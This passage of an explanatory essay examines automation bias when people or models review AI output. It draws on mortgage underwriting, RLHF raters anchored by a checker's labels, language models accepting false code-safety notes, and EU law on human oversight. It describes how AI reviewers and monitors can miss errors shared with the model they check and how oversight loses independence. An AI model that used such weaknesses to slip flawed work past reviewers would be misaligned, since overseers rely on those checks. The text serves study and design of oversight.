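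The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants rated their confidence in each possible answer before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

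Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. Average accuracy was 74% without the research guide and 73% with it, so after hours of checking, participants were about as accurate as if they had copied the AI's answers.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. An AI's answer about a contract may contain several true statements about the law and still reach the wrong conclusion, and someone who confirms those statements can easily feel they have confirmed the answer. But a question that misled the AI might also lead a person searching the web to misleading material. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to take the questions the AI got wrong and compare people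 who saw its answers with people who didn't.

Ten other people, not randomly assigned, researched the questions without any AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people this is only suggestive, but the AI's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the best.

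### How a rater's mistakes reach the next model

When a rater wrongly defers to a program, the mistake can affect how a model answers many later questions, while the same mistake by a loan underwriter results in one bad loan.

In an invented example, a company collects 1,000 answers for training, and 60 of them misread the same legal rule. A checking model misses the error and labels all 60 correct. Raters who hadn't seen the label would reject 40 of them, so their ratings would mostly discourage the mistake. Raters who have seen it reject only 15 and approve the other 45, so training will tend to make the next model repeat the mistake.

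Collecting more ratings would make this worse when raters have seen the label. If three people judge each answer separately and the company takes the majority view, the share of these answers it rejects rises from 67% to about 74% when the raters haven't seen the label, but falls from 25% to about 16% when they have. A majority vote corrects occasional mistakes, but here most raters wrongly accept the same answers. The company could also take the raters' agreement with each other and with the checking model as a sign of quality.

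The error can then recur. In some proposals that Recchia and colleagues describe, models trained to predict human preferences help train more capable ones. A model that had learned from anchored ratings would approve the same misreading when used as the checker. Another proposal rewards a model according to how confident a rater is that its answer is right. If research makes raters more confident in wrong answers, as it did in the second study, those answers would earn a larger reward.

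This chain of effects is an inference, because the experiments measured people's judgements and did not train a new model on them. Recchia and colleagues did try to pass on good judgement by training a model on 72 records of how the two best researchers had worked. The model did no better than one they simply asked for the answer.

### A model in place of the human reviewer

Companies could respond to tired or deferential reviewers by replacing them with another model. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes an OpenAI feature that gives a separate reviewer agent final approval of borderline actions. A model doesn't get bored and has no bonus at stake, so this should remove some causes of poor review, though not necessarily deference.

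Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models functions from real software and asked whether each contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a static-analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false, either describing a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The models had the code and could have verified every note against it. The study covered 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four companies.

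False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. When a note said that a check was missing, the models often looked for it and found it. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points.

Experienced radiologists were likewise better at dismissing an AI's false alarms than at finding what it had missed, but they had no particular spot to examine when the AI missed something. Here, the false assurances named a specific check that the models could have looked for, so the models seem to have required less proof to accept a note saying the code was safe than a note warning of a problem.

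In a small preliminary test, a model sometimes dropped its own correct judgement and followed a note instead, as clinicians sometimes did after bad advice. Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement did not carry over to new code. Adding the word "Verify" also did not help the students in Skitka's flying task.

A separate checking step worked better. Liu and Gao had the model check each note against the code on its own, then perform the audit with the refuted notes marked as refuted. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs of functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. The results show that adding a second model doesn't by itself provide an independent review, though the size of the effect may differ in whole programs because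 the study used isolated functions in two programming languages.

### How far the mortgage comparison carries over

Countrywide's specialists had a goal of 30 loans a month, and the software company's engineers had a target for merged pull requests. Work counted toward both targets whether or not anyone had examined it. But the software company did not replace its reviewers with untrained staff, and nothing in the study suggests that it cut the pay of slow reviewers. Refusing an agent's command also has smaller consequences than refusing a loan, because the agent usually just has to try again, while the lender loses a sale. The testers still approved the dangerous commands, which suggests that habit influenced them more than pressure did.

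In both settings the first stage also depends on information it cannot confirm. CLUES used whatever income a processor had typed in. Claude Code's classifier relies on the user's messages to determine what the user wants, and an AI code reviewer may lack the reason for a requested change. Kamalı and colleagues point out that human reviewers often lack this background too. A reviewer who can find out the reason has more to contribute than one who rereads the code, just as an underwriter who phones an employer contributes more than one who recalculates a credit score.

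An AI reviewer may overlook a mistake for the same reason that a related model made it. The mortgage case has no real equivalent, because borrowers did not share Loan Prospector's blind spots. Suppose that 10 of 100 code changes are defective and that the AI reviewer passes all 90 sound ones. If it misses two of the defects, about 2% of the changes it approves are bad. If it is related to the model that wrote the code and misses six, about 6% are bad. A human reviewer who has learned to trust the first kind of approval will trust the second too much, because both look the same on the screen. These studies do not show how often related models share mistakes in this way.

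Feedback on mistaken approvals also arrives at very different speeds. A mortgage may take years to default, by which time the underwriter may have changed jobs. Faulty code can crash within hours, so a reviewer has a better chance of learning which approvals to doubt, but only when the mistakes cause visible failures. Quick feedback that nearly everything is fine can also teach people to expect no defects, as it did in the experiments on rare targets. A wrong training rating is even harder to notice than a bad mortgage because it causes no default or crash. The company may learn of it only when the finished model starts making the same mistake.

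## Which procedures keep the human check independent?

A lender that suspects its underwriters of deferring to a program can respond in several ways, each of which addresses a different cause. Hiding the program's verdict has little effect on an underwriter who loses a bonus with every refusal, and underwriters who no longer recognise forged pay slips will not catch many more of them under a fairer bonus.

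| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The approval sways reviewers | They record a decision before seeing it | A full review of every file |
| Refusing costs reviewers too much | Refusing takes no more effort than approving, and nobody can punish a reviewer for stopping a case | More sound cases refused or delayed |
| Reviewers have lost attention or skill | Managers plant defective cases and schedule work without the program | Time spent on test files, and more false alarms |
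| Most approved cases don't need a second look | The program decides where it is reliable, and people get the rest | Nobody sees the program's confident mistakes |

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions", procedures that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance. Liu and Gao give the example of asking people for their own decision before showing them the AI's.

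Showing reviewers the automated verdict later may help even if they don't record their own decision first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read background information and estimated a quantity. An anchoring number influenced their estimates more when they saw it before the information than when they saw it afterwards. The paper's stated effect size doesn't match its own averages, so only the direction of the result is usable. The result suggests that a lender could reduce the verdict's influence on reviewers just by moving "accept" from the first screen of the file to the last.

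Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation protects their first decision better than their final one. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested recorded their own figure first, then moved an average of 51% of the way to the AI's. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), which models several ways of using AI advice, is therefore too optimistic in assuming that anchoring occurs only when people see the recommendation before judging for themselves.

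The lender therefore also needs a rule for what happens when the two verdicts differ. If an underwriter can quietly withdraw a refusal after seeing that the program accepted the loan, making the first decision independently achieves little. The lender could let the refusal stand until a second underwriter has read the file without knowing which verdict came from the program and which from the first underwriter. In the running example, a careful reviewer would refuse eight defective files and 81 sound ones among the 820 that the program approved, so the second underwriter would have 89 files to read.

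Two of the field studies used something close to this procedure. The Colombian credit committees made a provisional decision before seeing the score and almost never reversed it afterward. In German breast screening, radiologists saw alerts for suspicious scans only after their own reading. The alerts supplemented the radiologist's search without replacing it, but they could only correct misses. A lender worried about wrong approvals has the opposite problem, because the reviewer has to correct the program's mistakes.

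The procedure gives up most of the labour the program was supposed to save. If a full review takes an hour, reviewing all 820 approved files takes 820 hours and stops eight defective loans, or about 100 hours for each. A lender could require it for a random tenth of approved files, but would then stop about one defective loan at most. A sample of that size is more useful for measuring reviewers than for catching defects. Another policy in *When is using AI the rational choice?* is to accept the AI's answer when its confidence is high, and to have people solve only the remaining cases before they see its advice.

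### Making refusal as easy as approval

Removing the extra work of refusing would be easy, but the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that it would mainly change reviewers' decision threshold. Making refusal and approval equally easy is worthwhile where a missed defect does much more harm than a wrongful refusal, although it won't teach reviewers to recognise defects.

A lender that wants to keep written reasons for refusals can ask for them on approvals too, so that refusing a loan doesn't take more work than approving one. But underwriters may then write the same sentence on every file.

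Checklists carry a similar risk. In a preliminary test by Liu and Gao, a language model judged 11 of 30 pairs of functions correctly when given facts from a code-analysis tool, but only five or six when given the same facts as a checklist. The model called more functions safe after working through the checklist. The test was tiny and did not involve human reviewers, but a person could also complete a checklist and wrongly assume there was nothing left to find.

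How reviewers are paid also matters. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide on applications after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used "soft" information, such as impressions of a business that don't fit into a database. They added less when they were tired, averse to the algorithm or had interests that conflicted with the company's. Soft information was worth more when the company judged officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved. Countrywide did the reverse in its High Speed Swim Lane. The study uses the lender's own records, and pay schemes were not randomly assigned, so officers on different schemes may have differed in other ways.

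There is much less evidence for protecting a reviewer's authority to stop a case. Countrywide and Nomura both disregarded objections from people who handled or checked their loans, so a lender has good reason to let only someone outside sales overturn a refusal, and to require a written explanation. But neither company tried this, so neither case shows how many bad loans it would stop. Protecting refusals also delays loans to sound borrowers when the reviewer is wrong. In the Kentucky and child-welfare cases, protecting a wrong decision would keep people in jail or put families through needless investigations.

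### Planted defects and practice without the program

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the machine reveals the test. Managers learn how often each screener finds the inserted weapons. A lender could test its reviewers in a similar way, using copies of old applications with known defects, such as a forged pay slip that the program once failed to detect.

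Planted cases should counter the low-prevalence effect by making defects less rare. In the running example, adding 39 planted files to the 820 approved ones gives 49 defects in 859 files. An underwriter who reads ten files a day would then meet a defect about every two days instead of every eight. Planted files also give the underwriter prompt feedback, while feedback from real loans may take years.

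The experiments with short bursts of frequent targets are encouraging, but they showed a benefit only within a single session, and a lender can't learn from them how often to repeat the exercise. The bursts mostly changed how readily people reported a target, rather than how well they could distinguish targets from everything else.

Planted files lower the odds that a file is sound from 81 to one to about 17 to one, and an underwriter who adjusts to those odds will refuse files on much weaker evidence. That would be right if missing a defect were about five times as bad as refusing a sound borrower. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the underwriter would refuse too many people.

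The test files also have to be realistic. If every planted defect is a mismatched font, underwriters will mainly learn to spot mismatched fonts. The defects should be ones the program tends to miss. Somebody outside the underwriting team must keep a list of the test files so that nobody funds one by mistake.

Regular work without the program is meant to preserve reviewers' skill, much as pilots practise flying by hand, but the colonoscopy studies only weakly support this. The Polish doctors were still working without AI nearly half the time when their unaided detection rate fell. If the fall reflected worse performance rather than different patients, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

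Underwriters who work unaided also lose the program's help on some real cases. A lender can avoid most of that loss by running the program in the background and comparing the two verdicts after the underwriter has decided. The underwriter gets practice, the program can still catch a mistake, and the recorded decisions are useful for an audit.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

If the program is reliable on some cases, the lender can stop asking people to check them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) tested this approach on fact-checking. American volunteers, who could search the web, decided whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and the more accurate they were, the better their chance of earning a further $20.

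The AI was GPT-4o, without access to the web. The researchers adjusted its output so that it was calibrated, which means that of the statements to which it gave a 70% chance of being true, about 70% were true. Someone who always followed a calibrated AI would be right 70% of the time on those statements. If the AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, following it produces the right answer with probability

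the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. When that probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, they did better than the AI alone. At 0.5, for example, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI was no better than chance. Outside that range, they did worse than the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several policies, then tested them on new participants. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting zero human time for those the AI decided.

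| Who decided | What people saw | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three probabilities, for "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
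| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the share of true statements among the uncertain ones | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so dividing the work was more accurate than leaving it all to the AI or all to people. Once the AI had decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its verdict on the rest made no detectable difference to accuracy. A lender could therefore keep the human judgement independent by hiding the AI's verdict on uncertain cases, with little loss of accuracy.

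These participants gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias, mainly because they were too sure of what they had found themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. At least 7.7% of their mistakes came from combining the evidence badly rather than from lacking it.

Participants in the fact-checking task put in 9% to 11% less effort, on three measures, when they could see the AI's probability, but the value of the information outweighed the lost effort. Dell'Acqua found a drop of nearly 40% among recruiters with a more precise program, and a drop that large can justify giving people less precise advice. The right amount to disclose seems to depend on the task, so a lender would have to test it on its own staff.

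The experiment also suggests that the best division of labour can change quickly. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, a much smaller share of statements would be worth sending to people, and the best combined system would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

Mortgage lenders have skipped human review of automated approvals since the 1990s, when CLUES sent approved loans straight to funding. In the running example, this would save 820 reviews and let all ten defective approvals through. If reviewers have become so lenient that they would stop only three of the ten, a lender loses little by dropping the review.

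But the policy depends on knowing when the program is reliable, and a program can assign high confidence to an application with an invented income. The lender could still automate the credit judgement and have people verify income on every file, or at least on a random sample.

### Showing loan evaluators the program's reasons

In the closest field test in lending, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The test gave evaluators more information about the algorithm's verdict instead of hiding it. Its four conditions varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale.

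The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the size of the benefit varied between the four combinations. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from the fairly few cases in which the evaluators corrected its mistakes.

The account calls the procedure "structured disagreement", and according to its introduction, the researchers encouraged loan officers to evaluate the recommendations critically. Asked how they did this, Lu says the experiment varied whether loan officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Officers who saw these factors did not disagree with the recommendations much more often, but their disagreements were more likely to be right.

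Evaluators were most useful when the algorithm's output seemed contradictory. In a hypothetical case, a program might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record as the most important factors. An evaluator who sees those factors, and not just the recommendation, can tell that something may be wrong. Other differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement but did not improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

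According to Lu, the collaboration reduced rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted. This improvement came from correcting particular cases rather than approving more people overall. But the algorithm was too strict, so the experiment gives much less reason to think that seeing the rationale would help an underwriter catch a wrong "accept", especially one based on a false income, because the reasons for that approval would look consistent.

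Neither the abstract nor Lu's account gives the number of loans or the error rates, so it is hard to judge how much a lender would gain. A related experiment with a large Asian microloan company supports the same conclusion. Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

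Research reviewed by Liu and Gao found that an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An underwriter can check an explanation such as "income of $8,000 a month, see page 4", whereas "strong overall profile" mainly gives them a reason to agree.

### Auditing the reviewers

A lender can find out whether any of these remedies is necessary by measuring how many defects its reviewers catch with and without the approval on the screen. Suppose it wants to be able to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 50%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of defective files that each group must review:

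n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 38.4

The 0.65 is the average of the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. Rounded up, the result is 39 defective files per group.

At the 1.2% defect rate among approved files, the lender would need about 3,200 files per group to find 39 defective ones, or some 6,400 reviews for two groups. Someone would then have to re-underwrite the files to find out which were defective, and that second check could miss the same well-hidden defects as the first. If the lender plants the defects, each group needs only 39 defective files, mixed in with ordinary ones, and the lender knows the right answers in advance.

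Smaller differences take far more defects to detect. Telling 80% from 70% requires about 290 in each group, which would mean some 24,000 ordinary approved files or 290 planted ones.

The formula also assumes that each result is independent, which is untrue if the same few people review all the files. Suppose each reviewer gets five planted files and the results for any one reviewer have a correlation of 0.1. The lender then needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many planted files, or about 55 in each group, spread over 11 reviewers.

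Half of the reviewers should not see the automated approval, so that the lender can measure its effect on the catch rate. If all reviewers see "accept" and catch 50% of the planted defects, the approval may have misled them, or the defects may be hard to find. If reviewers who can't see it catch 80% on the same files, the approval is lowering the catch rate by 30 percentage points. If they also catch 50%, hiding the approval would not help, and the lender should consider training, better documents or more time.

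The lender should also count wrongful refusals. Suppose reviewers who can't see the approval refuse 10% of sound files, and the catch rate drops to 50% among reviewers who can. If seeing the approval only makes reviewers require stronger evidence before refusing a file, the usual bell-curve model predicts that they will refuse just under 2% of sound files, which might be worth the lower catch rate. If they still refuse 10%, they have become worse at telling good loans from bad ones. About 125 sound files in each group would be enough to tell these two outcomes apart.

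Randomly assigning each reviewer to see the approval on every file or on none avoids two problems with a simpler design, in which every reviewer sees it on half of the files. The first is that reviewers may respond differently depending on how often they see approvals. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to an algorithm's recommendations when they appear in a larger share of cases. If underwriters behave like this, results from the simpler design could mislead a lender that wants to know how they act when they see approvals on every file. The second problem is that habits can also carry over from one file to the next.

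The group that doesn't see the program's decisions must receive referred files as well as approved ones, or its members will know that the program approved everything they read. Managers also shouldn't question those reviewers about refusals that contradict the program, since that would bring back the pressure to approve. Even then, a test lasting one afternoon measures only the immediate effect of seeing the approval. Reviewers who have lost attention or skill over several years may do badly in both groups, so the lender should continue the test for months and include some equally trained newcomers.

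### What European law requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include ones that assess people's credit. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay alert to the risk that they will trust the output too much or without thinking, which the article calls automation bias.

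Most of these requirements concern what a reviewer can do. A lender could give underwriters an override button and a warning about automation bias, but still pay them by the loan and leave "accept" at the top of every file. It is arguable whether such oversight would count as effective, because the article sets no minimum rate for catching errors and does not require reviewers to decide before seeing the output.

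The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an independent check in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The reviewers still know that the system has found a match, which could sway all of them.

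The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment according to the National Law Review, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lender could therefore keep using an old system for years without having to meet Article 14.

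Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to argue that a human signature takes their decisions outside this rule.

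The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

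The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's final act counted, borrowers could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

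Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to state one's view and to contest the decision. The court left the German judges to decide whether a German law on scoring met these conditions.

The test in the ruling is how much the score influences the outcome, which is more demanding than whether a person signed. But the ruling protects borrowers, and a borrower whose bad loan is approved has little reason to complain. The case also involved a score from a separate company, so it does not directly settle what happens when a bank's underwriters follow the bank's own program. A bank that wanted to show that its reviewers reach their own conclusions would have better evidence if it compared their decisions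 with and without the score.

### Does awareness help?

Article 14 relies partly on reviewers knowing about automation bias, but there is only weak evidence that knowing about it is enough. Teaching Skitka's students about the two kinds of error reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Omission errors matter more when reviewing approved loans, because the reviewer mostly has to find problems that the program did not mention. Instructions to verify did not reliably help Skitka's students or the language models that Liu and Gao tested.

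Warning reviewers against over-relying on the AI could even do harm. Participants in the fact-checking experiment trusted their own findings too much, even after answering questions to confirm they understood that the AI was calibrated. Such a warning would probably have lowered their accuracy. Before warning its underwriters, a lender needs to know whether they rely on the program too much or too little.

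The EU has meanwhile relaxed a related duty on training. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Under the 2026 regulation, companies need only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because lawmakers concluded that the stricter duty was a burden and did not suit every company.
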